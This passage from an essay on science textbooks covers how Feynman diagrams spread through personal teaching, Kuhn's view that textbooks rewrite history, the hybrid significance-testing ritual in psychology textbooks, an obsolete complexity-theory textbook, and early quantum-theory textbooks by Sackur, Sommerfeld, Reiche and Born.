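In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, David Kaiser describes a case where the effects of teachers and texts are easier to separate. In 1948 Richard Feynman showed a meeting of theorists a new way to organise calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces. To work out how two electrons repel each other, physicists add up all the ways the electrons can exchange photons, the particles of light. Each way adds a term to the calculation, and it was easy to lose one among hundreds. Feynman drew each way as a diagram, with straight lines for electrons and wavy lines for photons. Every point where the lines meet contributes a factor of e, the electron's charge. An exchange of one photon has two such points, which give a factor of e², or about 1/137. Two photons can be exchanged in nine ways, but each has four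 such points and so matters far less. The physicist translates each diagram into an integral and adds the results, stopping when the remaining terms are too small to matter.

Feynman's audience could not follow him. Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who had discussed the method with him at length, published step-by-step rules for it in 1949. Any physicist with access to a library could then look up how to draw the diagrams and translate them into equations, but very few learned that way. Dyson taught the other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students and colleagues. These people submitted more than four-fifths of the articles using the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. The great majority of the 114 authors had learned from Dyson or his pupils, and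 all but two of the others had dealt directly with Feynman. One of Dyson's first pupils told a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his topic or leave, because nobody there could teach him the method. Soviet physicists took up the diagrams at a comparable rate only in the mid-1950s, when they began meeting American physicists again.

In *Tools without Theories*, a review of Kaiser's book on the diagrams, Smeenk summarises the finding as "almost no pedagogy at a distance". This should make historians cautious about crediting a textbook with skills that its readers may have learned from a teacher. But most of the printed instructions in those years were research articles. One of the first textbooks on the method, by Josef Jauch and Fritz Rohrlich, came out in 1955, after the period Kaiser counted. His figures show that students could not easily learn the method from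 papers, but they do not show how well students could have learned it from a book of graded exercises.

Personal teaching also led to local differences in how physicists drew and used the diagrams. Cornell students' diagrams grew more like one another's and less like those drawn at Columbia, Rochester or Chicago. Teachers at Columbia kept to Dyson's rules, while Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley almost entirely dismissed them. A sociologist who counted diagrams in the *Physical Review* would have seen that physicists shared a tool, but could easily have missed how differently they understood it.

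In electrodynamics, physicists could find their mistakes. A student and two young researchers spent the winter of 1950 exchanging letters about why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation. Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll published a value for the electron's magnetism that agreed closely with experiment, and eight years later other physicists found algebraic errors in their calculation that affected the fifth decimal place. For the forces inside the nucleus, the factor corresponding to 1/137 was somewhere between 7 and 57, so more complicated diagrams contributed more and the sum never converged. Feynman warned Enrico Fermi in 1951 not to believe any such calculation. Even so, more than half of the articles using diagrams between 1949 and 1954 applied them to nuclear topics, often as pictures or as a way of classifying reactions.

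The homework may help to explain this. Teachers often asked students only to draw the right diagrams for a problem, not to translate them into mathematics. Students could do this correctly even for a force whose effects nobody could calculate. Teachers can therefore drill students on exercises with agreed answers even when the research question has none, which may leave students overconfident in the tool.

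### Can drilled students overturn what they learned?

If exercises teach students to see problems as their teachers do, it is hard to explain how some students later prove their teachers wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper called Kuhn's normal scientist "a victim of indoctrination" who had learned a technique without asking why it worked. Badino and Navarro quote the historian Suman Seth's similar objection that disciplining "cannot produce people who themselves produce new knowledge".

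Seth's sentence goes too far if it covers all new knowledge. Bernoulli learned something new about water by treating it as a pendulum, and Kuhn thought exercises teach people to see such likenesses. The harder case is a scientist who rejects the theory behind the exercises. Kuhn replied that firmly trained people know precisely what to expect, so they notice when it doesn't happen. By 1859 astronomers could calculate planetary orbits from Newton's theory so exactly that they noticed a discrepancy of less than a minute of arc per century in Mercury's orbit. Schindler adds that only students have to take a theory on authority. Researchers can judge it for themselves, and they keep it because it has worked and they have nothing better. Astronomers also looked hard for an explanation of Mercury's orbit, which dogmatists would have had little reason to do.

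This is a good answer to Popper, but it explains how trained scientists find a problem, not how anyone thinks of the theory that solves it. Kuhn observed in *Structure* that the inventors of new paradigms are nearly always very young or new to the field, which suggests that long drilling does not help much with inventing theories. Training can also hide anomalies. Lydia Patton, in a chapter of Mizrahi's *The Kuhnian Image of Science* (2018), imagines a scientist who has learned that batteries contain fluid, and who therefore looks past a stack of dry cells and reports that there are no batteries in the room.

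Warwick and Kaiser tried to strengthen Kuhn's account with ideas from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault described how schools, like prisons and armies, watch people, compare them with a norm and examine them. He thought this kind of power gives people abilities as well as restricting them. The Tripos fits his description well, because coaches and examiners controlled how students spent their days, and the students learned to solve problems that had been beyond them. Warwick and Kaiser argued that small daily practices like these can add up to historical change.

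Badino and Navarro think this combination, which its authors called "Foukuhnian", does not answer Seth's objection. It explains where new abilities come from, but not why a few people use them to challenge the theory they were taught. They also point out that Foucault wrote almost nothing about textbooks and considered theoretical physics too complicated a case for his own approach. They prefer an idea from the philosopher Nancy Nersessian, who argued that students learning a theory have to rebuild their concepts much as the scientists who first devised it did. If she is right, learning a science already gives students practice in changing one. But most students finish with the theory in the textbook, so a separate explanation is still needed for why a few go on to replace it.

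## How textbooks rewrite history and hide disagreement

Students who learn a theory from a textbook also pick up a story about how scientists arrived at it. In "The Invisibility of Revolutions", a chapter of *Structure*, Kuhn argued that this story is usually wrong. He wanted to explain why most scientists think science grows by adding one discovery to another when, by his account, it has gone through many revolutions.

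His explanation was that scientists learn their history from textbooks, and the public learns it from popular books modelled on them. Textbooks include only a little history, in an opening chapter or in scattered references to great names. Their authors choose earlier work that helps to state or solve today's problems, so earlier scientists appear to have worked on those same problems, each adding a brick to the building. When a revolution changes the problems, authors choose different parts of the past, and the history again appears to lead smoothly to the current theory.

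Newton, for example, credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a body fall a distance proportional to the square of the time. Galileo did find that distance and time are related in this way, so that a stone that falls about five metres in one second falls about twenty in two. But he rarely mentioned forces when he discussed falling bodies. The question of what force would produce such a motion came from Newton's own mechanics, and by crediting Galileo with the answer, Newton hid the fact that the question was new.

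John Dalton, the English chemist who worked out the weights of atoms, also rewrote his own past. His three accounts of how he reached his theory contradict one another, but all make him appear to have been interested from early on in the proportions in which elements combine. According to Kuhn, Dalton came to those problems only when he already had their solutions, near the end of his creative work. He had started from questions in physics and meteorology, and all three accounts omit the revolutionary step of bringing those questions into chemistry.

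Kuhn's last example is the definition of a chemical element, which textbooks credit to Robert Boyle's *Sceptical Chymist* of 1661. Boyle said that he was only paraphrasing a traditional definition, and he gave it to argue that elements do not exist. Kuhn admitted that the mistake is trivial in itself, but he objected to the idea that somebody invents a concept by writing down a definition. Chemists came to use the definition very differently even though its wording hardly changed between Aristotle and modern textbooks. Lavoisier, for example, began to count a substance as simple until somebody decomposed it.

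Only the Boyle example is about textbooks. Newton and Dalton were writing about their predecessors or themselves. Kuhn asserted, without counting cases, that textbook authors regularly complete the rewriting of history that such accounts begin. Still, the claim fits Lavoisier, who deliberately left the history of chemistry out of his *Traité*.

### Is false history useful?

Kuhn thought textbook authors had good reasons for all this. Scientists have worked hard to discard their old mistakes, and students have little use for them. Even the Boyle story is useful for teaching, because beginners learn from it that chemistry has a past and that chemists are supposed to invent concepts.

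In *Historiography, Teleology, and Kuhn's Last Writings*, Pinto de Oliveira discusses lectures from late in Kuhn's life in which he went further, arguing that scientists need to see themselves as taking part in a long historical process. Kuhn thought a history that credits past heroes with pieces of current knowledge gives scientists this identity better than an accurate one would. He called such history a lie, though "a noble one", and acknowledged that he was exaggerating.

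Science teachers have trained scientists without much accurate history. *A Role for History and Philosophy* quotes a 1963 statement by a British teachers' association that many teachers with degrees think scientifically because of their training but do not understand the basic nature and aims of science. This is roughly what Kuhn would have expected, but it doesn't show that accurate history would have harmed their scientific thinking.

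In 1974, Stephen Brush, a physicist turned historian, published an article in *Science* called "Should the History of Science Be Rated X?" Historians had been finding that eminent scientists often departed from the methods their successors taught. Brush warned that teachers who wanted students to think of scientists as neutral fact-finders should keep away from this research, though he thought it might be useful to those who wanted to counteract the dogmatism of textbooks. In 1979, the philosopher Harvey Siegel criticised the idea of distorting history for science students. Brush replied twice, according to his own list of the exchange.

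Physics teachers were still arguing about this in 2012. In *Should the History of Science Be Rated X?*, a mailing-list post named after Brush's article, one teacher is more comfortable with teaching ideas in their historical order if the controversy and confusion are included. *"Textbook Science" before and after Structure* reports that current science textbooks still present results without their history. It adds that Kuhn, like his mentor James Conant, favoured teaching through historical case studies. Conant designed his for students who were not going to be scientists, which makes Kuhn's preference easier to reconcile with the noble lie.

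Kuhn's defence works best for settled disputes. A chemist loses little by not knowing why anyone believed in phlogiston. The defence is much weaker when experts are still divided, because students may then misunderstand the methods they use every day, as happened to psychologists with statistics.

### Two ways to test a hypothesis

Suppose a psychologist asks 20 students to learn some word lists by repeating them and others by imagining pictures. Fifteen remember more with pictures. Does imagining pictures help people remember words?

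The British statistician Ronald Fisher would start with a *null hypothesis*, the hypothesis that the experiment may nullify. Here, the null hypothesis is that the two methods are equally good, so each student is as likely to do better with one as with the other. If that is true, the chance that 15 or more of the 20 would do better with pictures is 2.1%. This is the *p-value*, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. In 1935 Fisher called 5% a "usual and convenient" standard and described experimenters as ignoring results that don't meet it. The psychologist's result meets it, so she rejects the null hypothesis. If only 14 students had done better with pictures, the p-value would have been 5.8%, and she would have drawn no conclusion, because Fisher's test cannot confirm a null hypothesis.

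By 1956 Fisher had turned against using a fixed significance level, which he called "absurdly academic". *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) explains that he now wanted researchers to report the exact p-value and let their colleagues weigh it. A psychologist, for example, would publish p = .021 without making a yes-or-no decision.

The Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman and his colleague Egon Pearson objected that Fisher tested one hypothesis without stating the alternative. Under their rules, the psychologist must state two hypotheses before the experiment, for example that pictures make no difference and that 80% of students do better with them. She then picks a cut-off by weighing two errors. If she recommends pictures when at least 14 students do better with them, she has a 5.8% chance of recommending a useless method (called α) and an 8.7% chance of rejecting a good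 one (called β). A cut-off of 15 would reduce α to 2.1% but raise β to 19.6%. If both errors are too likely, she needs more students.

Suppose that missing a good method would be a serious mistake, so she chooses 14 as the cutoff. Fifteen students do better with pictures, and she acts as if the second hypothesis were true. Her error rate, α, is 5.8%, and it would be the same if all 20 students had done better, because it measures how often the rule goes wrong in the long run when pictures don't help. Fisher's 2.1%, by contrast, depends on the data. If only 13 students had done better, she would have acted as if pictures made no difference, while Fisher would have concluded nothing.

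Fisher thought this was suitable for checking the quality of factory goods but not for science, since scientists don't run the same experiment again and again. The two sides never settled the quarrel, and Neyman eventually moved to Berkeley.

### One procedure for psychologists

Most psychology students heard nothing about it. Their textbooks taught a single procedure, now usually called null-hypothesis significance testing. Gigerenzer and colleagues, who are among its harshest critics, call it the "null ritual" and describe three steps:

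1. State a null hypothesis of no difference or no correlation, without saying what your own hypothesis or any other predicts.
2. Reject the null hypothesis if p is below 5%, and in that case accept your own hypothesis.
3. Do this every time.

A psychologist who follows these steps with the word lists finds p = .021, writes "p < .05", and concludes that pictures improve memory. She calculated the p-value after the experiment, as Fisher would have. She then treats 5% as the chance that she is wrong, which resembles Neyman and Pearson's α, but she never chose an alternative or calculated β. Fisher also would not have let her accept her own hypothesis just because she had rejected the null.

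According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, no statistician invented this hybrid. They blame the people who wrote statistics textbooks for psychology and education students. These writers rarely named Fisher, Neyman or Pearson except to thank them for permission to reprint tables. William Hays was an exception. The second edition of his widely read textbook had a chapter on Bayesian statistics, which calculates the probability of a hypothesis, and a sentence on the progress from Fisher to Neyman and Pearson. He later removed both. When Gigerenzer asked him why, Hays said his publisher wanted a cookbook with a single recipe.

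Psychologists came to agree on a procedure that the experts had never agreed on, so their textbooks can't have been recording an expert consensus. This is better evidence that textbooks can produce agreement than anything in the history of chemistry.

But they had help from Fisher, who had himself supplied the 5% standard in 1935, and from journal editors. The editors gave psychologists a strong reason to follow the recipe, much as examiners at Cambridge gave students a reason to learn the new calculus notation. In 1962 Arthur Melton, the editor of a leading journal, made significance tests a condition of publication. In its 1974 manual, the American Psychological Association told authors to attribute results that just missed the usual level to chance, and to treat the results section "like an income tax return". Followers of B. F. Skinner had to start their own journal to publish their kind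 of experiment.

### What psychologists think a p-value means

The null hypothesis can have a 43% chance of being true when the p-value is 2.1%, though it is easy to mistake the p-value for that chance. Suppose that only one in ten memory techniques works, and that each of those helps 80% of students. If psychologists test 1,000 techniques on 20 students each, about 17 of the 100 that work will produce a score of exactly 15, as will about 13 of the 900 that don't. The null hypothesis is true in 13 of those 30 cases, or 43%.

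In *Misinterpretations of Significance* (2002), Haller and Krauss tested how well psychologists at six German universities understood statistical significance. They described an experiment with p = .01 and asked people to mark six statements as true or false, warning them that several or none might be correct. All six were false. The figures below show how many people in each group accepted them.

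| False statement | Psychology students (44) | Psychologists not teaching statistics (39) | Statistics teachers (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The null hypothesis is disproved | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| You have the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32% | 26% | 17% |
| The experimental hypothesis is proved | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| You can work out the probability that the experimental hypothesis is true | 59% | 33% | 33% |
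| You know the probability that rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake | 68% | 67% | 73% |
| If repeated many times, the experiment would give a significant result 99% of the time | 41% | 49% | 37% |
| At least one of the six | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The teachers did worse than their students on the statement about the chance of a mistaken rejection. The hybrid is most likely to cause this error, because Neyman and Pearson offered an error rate, but only for cases where the null hypothesis is true. Some teachers may have had that rate in mind when they ticked the statement, so the 80% may overstate their confusion.

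Gigerenzer and colleagues report similar results from elsewhere. In a 1986 British study, 97% of academic psychologists accepted at least one false statement. In 1995 Falk and Greenbaum had Israeli students read a well-known article warning against these errors and gave them the explicit option that none of the statements was correct, but only 13% chose it.

The textbooks contained the same errors. J. P. Guilford's textbook was first published in 1942 and was probably the most widely read of the next two decades. In it, he told students that a test could show a hypothesis to be "probably correct". *Hypothesis Testing and Confidence Interval Misinterpretations in textbooks* notes that Haller and Krauss found eight different interpretations of a significant result within three pages of another popular textbook.

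In *Failing Grade*, Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues (2019) checked 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the best-sellers in the United States and Canada. Of the 28 that defined or explained statistical significance, 25 (89%) got it wrong. Twenty-four of the explanations described a significant result as having less than a 5% probability of being due to chance. This is wrong because the calculation assumes that chance alone produced the result.

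The blog post *Failing grade, or a C+?* (2019) tentatively defends this wording. A generous reader could take it to mean that chance alone would seldom produce such a result, which is correct. But a student who reads it literally will believe something false about the probability of the hypothesis. Cassidy and colleagues think authors could fix many of the passages by adding that the test assumes the null hypothesis is true.

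None of this proves that the textbooks caused the errors. Cassidy and colleagues note that textbook authors may find the mistake tempting because, like other psychologists, they want to know how likely their hypotheses are. Still, the textbooks failed to correct the error and presented it confidently. Smyth found that writers of introductory psychology textbooks sounded surer of statistics than of psychology, so a confident tone is poor evidence that the experts agree.

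### The case for a common standard

The hybrid did give psychologists a rule they could all learn in one course and apply in the same way. An editor could use it to judge papers on subjects she knew little about. A fixed significance level also stops researchers from choosing a convenient one after seeing the data. In 1998 the psychologist Siu Chow was still defending the mechanical use of the 5% level, although by then he acknowledged that there were different theories of statistical inference.

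This is a serious argument, and critics who only tell researchers to think harder don't really answer it. But while the rule gave psychologists agreement on which results to call significant, they agreed much less on what that meant. The rule also left out a useful measure called *power*, the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect (1 − β in Neyman and Pearson's terms). In 1962 Jacob Cohen reported that experiments in a major psychology journal had on average about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. When Gigerenzer and a colleague checked the same journal 24 years later, power had fallen, and only 2 of 64 researchers mentioned it. In some 220 articles from 2000 to 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues found 9 researchers who had calculated it.

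They also describe an experiment that went wrong as a result. In 1978 two psychologists asked whether five- and six-year-olds judge the area of a rectangle by adding its height and width or by multiplying them. They made adding the null hypothesis, got a result that was not significant, and concluded that children add. But they had not worked out what results to expect if children multiply, and the children's answers were closer to those. The tests had less than a 10% chance of detecting multiplication if the children were doing it. A student who had learned Neyman and Pearson's method would have had to calculate that chance before starting.

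### A textbook overtaken by a proof

Several chapters of a new computer science textbook recently lost their foundation, including one on how hard it is to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments of true and false, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes how OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards.

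Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. For instance, they proved that if the hypothesis is true, nobody can find a group of k mutually connected points in a network much faster than by trying every group of k. That theorem is still correct, but it no longer gives a reason to think the search is hard. Fortnow and Gasarch point out that the search may still be hard.

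The textbook is *Computational Intractability*, by Erik Demaine, William Gasarch and Mohammad Hajiaghayi. In a 2026 blog post with Gasarch announcing the book, Lance Fortnow counts three obsolete chapters, one on this hypothesis and two on similar conjectures that Anthropic's algorithms refuted. Another chapter is about the Unique Games Conjecture, which is now a theorem. A reader commented that the book just needs a second edition.

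The reader is probably right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* says that philosophers dispute what a Kuhnian revolution would be and whether one has ever happened. But Kuhn expected a revolution to change a field's language, problems or standards. Here the problems and the standard of proof have not changed, and in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) Gasarch suggests replacing the hypothesis with a weaker one of the same kind, so this is a correction rather than a revolution. Researchers had not hidden their doubts either. Everyone called the claim a hypothesis, and in *On the Strong Exponential*, a talk from before the refutation, the speaker said he believed a stronger version was false, while admitting that most of his colleagues disagreed.

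Computer scientists may yet stop counting people's failure to find a faster algorithm as a reason to think a problem is hard. Two years before the refutation, Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing the hypothesis and the two similar conjectures. He began each time with the fact that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which he thought worth noting although it was not mathematical evidence. AI systems have now found faster algorithms for all three problems. If computer scientists stop relying on such failures, they will have to reconsider many of their other conjectures, and that would be closer to what Kuhn meant by a revolution.

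## Textbooks written before quantum theory was settled

Physicists wrote textbooks on quantum theory throughout the 1910s and early 1920s, although they disagreed about its foundations, most of which they had to replace in 1925. These books are counterexamples to Kuhn's claim that textbooks come only after a revolution. John Van Vleck, who wrote one of them, later supervised Kuhn's doctorate in physics at Harvard.

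Badino and Navarro collected ten studies of early quantum textbooks to argue that textbooks can be "active agents" in research. They reason that a radical idea remains isolated until someone works out how it fits with what physicists already know. An author who explains the idea to students has to do some of that work, so writing a textbook while a theory is unsettled can advance the science.

### Atomic physics from 1900 to 1925

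In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the light that hot bodies give off. To derive it, he divided energy into portions of size hν, where ν is a frequency and h is a constant now named after him. Five years later Albert Einstein suggested that light itself consists of such portions, but most physicists rejected the idea for nearly two decades.

In 1913 Niels Bohr applied Planck's constant to the hydrogen atom. He supposed that its one electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, which he numbered outwards, and that it gives off light when it jumps from one to another. The frequency of the light is the difference in energy divided by h. For a jump from orbit m to a smaller orbit n, this gives

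ν = N(1/n² − 1/m²)

Physicists had known the constant N only from measurement, but Bohr could calculate it from Planck's constant and the electron's mass and charge. N is about 3.29 × 10¹⁵ per second, so a jump from the third orbit to the second gives a frequency of 4.57 × 10¹⁴ per second, matching the red line in hydrogen's spectrum.

Bohr also corrected the spectroscopists who attributed a line at 468.6 nanometres to hydrogen, although it did not fit the formula for hydrogen's other lines. He said the line came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. Helium's nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which makes N four times as large, and a jump from the fourth orbit to the third then gives the right wavelength. Alfred Fowler, who had produced the line in his laboratory, agreed in April 1914.

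Nobody could say why the other orbits were forbidden. Physicists calculated the possible orbits from ordinary mechanics, as astronomers do for planets, and then discarded nearly all of them with a quantum rule. This mixture, now called the old quantum theory, worked well for hydrogen but failed for an ordinary helium atom, which has one more electron. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up orbits and calculated directly with the frequencies and intensities of the light that atoms emit. The next year Erwin Schrödinger described electrons as waves. The two theories, which physicists soon found to be equivalent, became quantum mechanics.

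### Sackur puts solids first

Otto Sackur, a physical chemist in Breslau, published his *Lehrbuch der Thermochemie und Thermodynamik* in 1912, before Bohr proposed his model of the atom. Badino (2013), in *Dissolving the Boundaries between Research and Pedagogy*, examines how Sackur taught specific heat, the heat needed to warm a substance by one degree. In the older theory, every atom in a solid vibrates and takes the same share of the energy at any temperature, so the specific heat should not change with temperature. But Heinrich Weber had reported in 1875 that the specific heat of carbon and some other solids does.

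In 1907 Einstein explained why diamond at room temperature has only about a quarter of the specific heat that the older theory predicts. If an atom vibrating at frequency ν can take up energy only in portions of hν, many atoms in a cold solid will not get even one. The atoms in diamond are light and tightly bound, so they vibrate fast and need portions so large that many get none even at room temperature.

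Textbook authors usually began with gases, which the older theory handled best, and left solids until last as an unsolved puzzle. Sackur reversed the order, putting Einstein's theory of solids in his second chapter, just after the definition of temperature. He gave gases much less attention because nobody yet had a quantum theory of them. He treated the two laws of thermodynamics as settled but warned that Einstein's theory was only a rough sketch. He also told students about an open problem he was working on himself, how to calculate a constant in the entropy of a gas. Chemists needed this constant to predict how far a reaction would go without first measuring it at some temperature. The resulting formula is still named after him.

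Other authors had read the same research but kept the old order, an approach Badino calls a "quarantine". Edward Washburn (1915) mentioned the quantum results but based his account of specific heat on the older theory, with an extra assumption to make it fit. William Lewis gave quantum theory a separate third volume in 1919 and recommended it to advanced students. Even Planck did not mention the quantum theory of solids in his thermodynamics textbook until the fifth edition, in 1917, and then only briefly. Sackur could therefore have kept the old order too.

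It is much harder to show that Sackur's choice to begin with solids had any effect. Karl Jellinek also began with solids in a large textbook of 1913, but Sackur had revised Jellinek's manuscript, so the similarity is little evidence of the printed book's influence. Sackur died in a laboratory explosion in 1914. An English translation of his book came out in 1917 and a second German edition in 1928. In the foreword to the 1928 edition, the chemist Fritz Haber wrote that some of the content was out of date but praised the book's clarity.

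Others besides Sackur wrote early textbooks. Gearhart (2013), in *Fritz Reiche's 1921 Quantum Theory Textbook*, describes several books from 1914 by physicists who were not deeply involved in quantum research. Siegfried Valentiner wrote two of them for students. Owen Richardson based another on his graduate course at Princeton and included a summary of Bohr's theory, which was then barely a year old.

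A defender of Kuhn could reply that the quantum revolution had already begun, and that these authors were teaching its first paradigm. This is plausible for books written after 1913, which could build on Bohr's atom, but less plausible for Sackur. Kuhn said that textbooks present an "already articulated body of problems, data, and theory", and in 1912 quantum theory consisted of a few successful results that even sympathetic authors hesitated to rely on.

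### How Sommerfeld's lectures became a book

The most important textbook of the old quantum theory was *Atombau und Spektrallinien* (Atomic Structure and Spectral Lines), by Arnold Sommerfeld, professor of theoretical physics in Munich. Eckert (2013), in *How Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model of the atom (1913-1916)*, traces the book's main ideas to a lecture course. Soon after Bohr's 1913 paper, Sommerfeld wrote to him that he admired the calculation of the Rydberg constant, N, but was still sceptical about atomic models in general. In the winter of 1914–15 he lectured on spectral lines and how magnetic fields split them. Johannes Stark had just reported that electric fields also split the lines of hydrogen, and that lines from higher orbits split into more parts.

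Sommerfeld suggested that each of Bohr's circular orbits, except the innermost, has one or more elliptical companions with the same energy. He found them by applying a quantum rule twice, once to the electron's angle and once to its distance from the nucleus:

∮ p dq = a whole number × h

Here q is the angle or the distance, and p is the matching momentum. The left-hand side multiplies p by each small change in q and adds the results over one full cycle. The energy depends only on the sum of the two whole numbers. The angle's number cannot be zero, so a sum of three allows a circle and two ellipses, and a sum of two allows a circle and one ellipse. Without an electric field, jumps between these two groups of orbits all produce light of the same frequency. An electric field shifts the orbits' energies by different amounts, so the single spectral line splits into several.

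Sommerfeld outlined this idea to his students about a year before other physicists could read it. Then the war took up his time. Bohr's new results in the autumn of 1915 prompted him to write up the idea, partly because Bohr had begun to discuss X-ray spectra, a speciality of the Munich physicists. Sommerfeld presented two provisional papers to the Bavarian Academy that winter and published a more polished one in a journal in July 1916. He refined the theory again for the book, which came out in 1919.

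The main text was fairly easy to read, and Sommerfeld put the harder mathematics in long notes at the end. He revised the book almost every year until 1924. In the third edition (1922), he added an "inner" quantum number, which he had introduced two years earlier to classify spectral lines that the orbits did not explain. The fourth edition covered Arthur Compton's discovery that X-rays lose energy when they bounce off electrons, as particles would. Badino and Navarro report Eckert's view that such a book is better understood as a process than as a fixed object.

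Frequent editions kept the book useful in a fast-moving field and gave Sommerfeld repeated chances to decide which new results mattered. But they also make his influence harder to measure. When a theory appears in the 1922 edition and in research papers of 1923, physicists may have learned it from the book or from the earlier papers Sommerfeld was summarising.

### A "Bible" of orbit models

According to Badino and Navarro, *Atombau* advertised a particular kind of quantum theory. Sommerfeld was mainly interested in models of the atom, which he analysed with methods that astronomers had developed for planets. The book brought these models and methods to a large audience and helped establish spectra as the main problem of quantum theory. Sommerfeld also promoted his approach on a tour of American universities in 1922–23. He later sent the University of Minnesota a copy of the English translation,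 dedicated to its graduate students.

The best evidence of *Atombau*'s reach comes from Harvard, where Edwin Kemble taught what seems to have been the only course of its kind in America. *Kuhn Losses Regained* (Midwinter and Janssen, 2012) calls the book the "Bible" of the old quantum theory and says that Kemble's course followed it closely. Van Vleck took the course soon after arriving at Harvard in 1920. As a student he also read a paper by Wolfgang Pauli on how gases respond to electric fields, but it made little impression on him. He then worked mostly on spectra for several years. In 1928 he wrote that chemists tended to think physicists were too entranced by spectral lines to notice anything else, which had been true of him a few years earlier.

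Van Vleck had not studied in Munich, so his training is a better test of the book's influence than the careers of Sommerfeld's own pupils. But Kemble was doing quantum research before the book came out, and his interests must have shaped the course. Spectra also provided extremely precise measurements to check theories against, so physicists would probably have concentrated on spectra without the book, though perhaps not so heavily on orbit models.

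Sommerfeld liked to get students to physical problems quickly, and didn't mind leaving gaps in the foundations. He told Einstein that he could only work on the techniques of the quanta, and that Einstein would have to provide the philosophy. Heisenberg and Pauli both trained under him, and if his teaching indoctrinated them, it didn't stop them from later helping to replace the orbits he taught.

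Sommerfeld published a supplementary volume on wave mechanics in 1929. He also continued to revise the original book, so a student could read about spectra and orbits in one volume and Schrödinger's waves in the other. Kuhn would have expected him to rewrite the original and hide the change. Sommerfeld kept the old theory visible, but he denied that there had been a revolution. That same year, he described the new physics as "a joyful advancement of what was already in existence".

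### Reiche leaves the questions open

Fritz Reiche, a former student of Planck's, published *Die Quantentheorie* in 1921. Much of it came from articles he had written for scientists in other fields. It had about 160 pages of text, followed by 25 pages of notes for readers who wanted the mathematics. Reiche covered nearly the whole subject, including specific heats, gases, atoms, molecules and X-rays, and treated the experimental successes of quantum theory as established.

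He left open the question of what the theory meant. He gave Einstein's arguments that light consists of quanta, then the objection that only waves seem to explain interference, in which two beams of light can cancel each other. He also described Planck's alternative, in which matter absorbs energy continuously but emits it in portions, and said that experiments had not yet ruled it out. In his conclusion, he warned readers to expect "bitter disappointment", because physicists had many quantum rules but were no closer to understanding them.

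Reviewers liked the book, though one in *Nature* thought Reiche had been rather too kind to Planck's alternative, which physicists later abandoned. The English translation went through three printings. For the last, in 1930, one of the translators and a colleague added a short outline of what had happened since 1922.

Reiche's uncertainty does not seem to have discouraged students. Hideki Yukawa, later a Nobel laureate, found a copy of his textbook as a schoolboy in Japan. He could not understand much of it, but he could tell that theoretical physics was in confusion, and he wrote that no other book had ever stimulated him more. Emilio Segrè, another future laureate, read it during boring lessons in Italy. Two famous readers are weak evidence about the rest, but they suggest that a textbook can attract newcomers to a field without making it look settled.

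Gearhart found little evidence beyond such anecdotes of who used the book. Most early quantum courses were for advanced students, and their teachers often relied on their own notes. The physicist Earle Kennard thought Reiche's book quite unsuitable for a class. Reiche's book and several of the others are textbooks only in a broad sense. A strict definition would remove a few of the counterexamples to Kuhn's claim about timing, but it would have to be very strict to exclude Valentiner's books.

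### Born looks for the breaking point

Max Born published his *Vorlesungen über Atommechanik* (Lectures on Atomic Mechanics) in 1925, from a course he had given at Göttingen in 1923–24. He called it "Volume I" because he expected the old quantum theory it presented to fail. He planned to describe the final theory in a second volume, which he warned might remain unwritten for many years. *On Max Born's "Vorlesungen ueber Atommechanik, Erster Band"* (Giulini, 2011) explains that Born intended the first volume as what he called "a logical experiment", in which he would state the old theory's principles clearly, deduce as much as possible from them, and find out where they broke down.

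One difficulty was that, when a particle moves in several directions at once, the totals on the left-hand side of the quantum rule depend on the coordinates the physicist uses. One set might give 2h for a certain orbit, which is allowed, while another gives 2.3h, which is not. Born's assistant Friedrich Hund proved that, under certain conditions, all acceptable choices of coordinates allow the same orbits. Born made this proof the centre of the book's second chapter. An author who wanted to deduce everything from a few principles needed the proof, though a physicist solving problems case by case could usually manage without it.

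The book's final sections, which Heisenberg outlined, cover the helium atom, where the theory fails. Born also told readers that nobody could observe an electron's path or how long it took to complete an orbit, and that the true laws would have to relate only observable quantities, such as energies and light frequencies. A few months after the book was finished, Heisenberg opened his 1925 paper with a very similar demand.

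In 1927 Born claimed that discussions with his collaborators while writing his textbook had prepared the way for Heisenberg's step. Midwinter and Janssen think it is unclear how much Heisenberg owed to those discussions. Van Vleck's textbook, by contrast, took time that he could have spent on the discovery. By 1924 he had two of the main ingredients of Heisenberg's theory, but he then spent nearly all his research time for two years on the book. He later told Kuhn that he would have had to be "considerably more perceptive" to do what Heisenberg did, so he might have missed the discovery even without the textbook.

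Born's second volume, written with Pascual Jordan, came out in 1930. It left out Schrödinger's waves and used only Heisenberg's approach, which Born and Jordan considered more fundamental. Pauli reviewed it savagely and ended by praising the print and the paper. Two of the founders of quantum mechanics had tried to steer students towards one form of it and largely failed, since physicists went on using waves for most calculations. Born and Jordan never published the volume on waves that they promised. Volume I stayed in use longer because physicists continued to cite its account of classical mechanics.

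### Van Vleck and the problems a new theory drops

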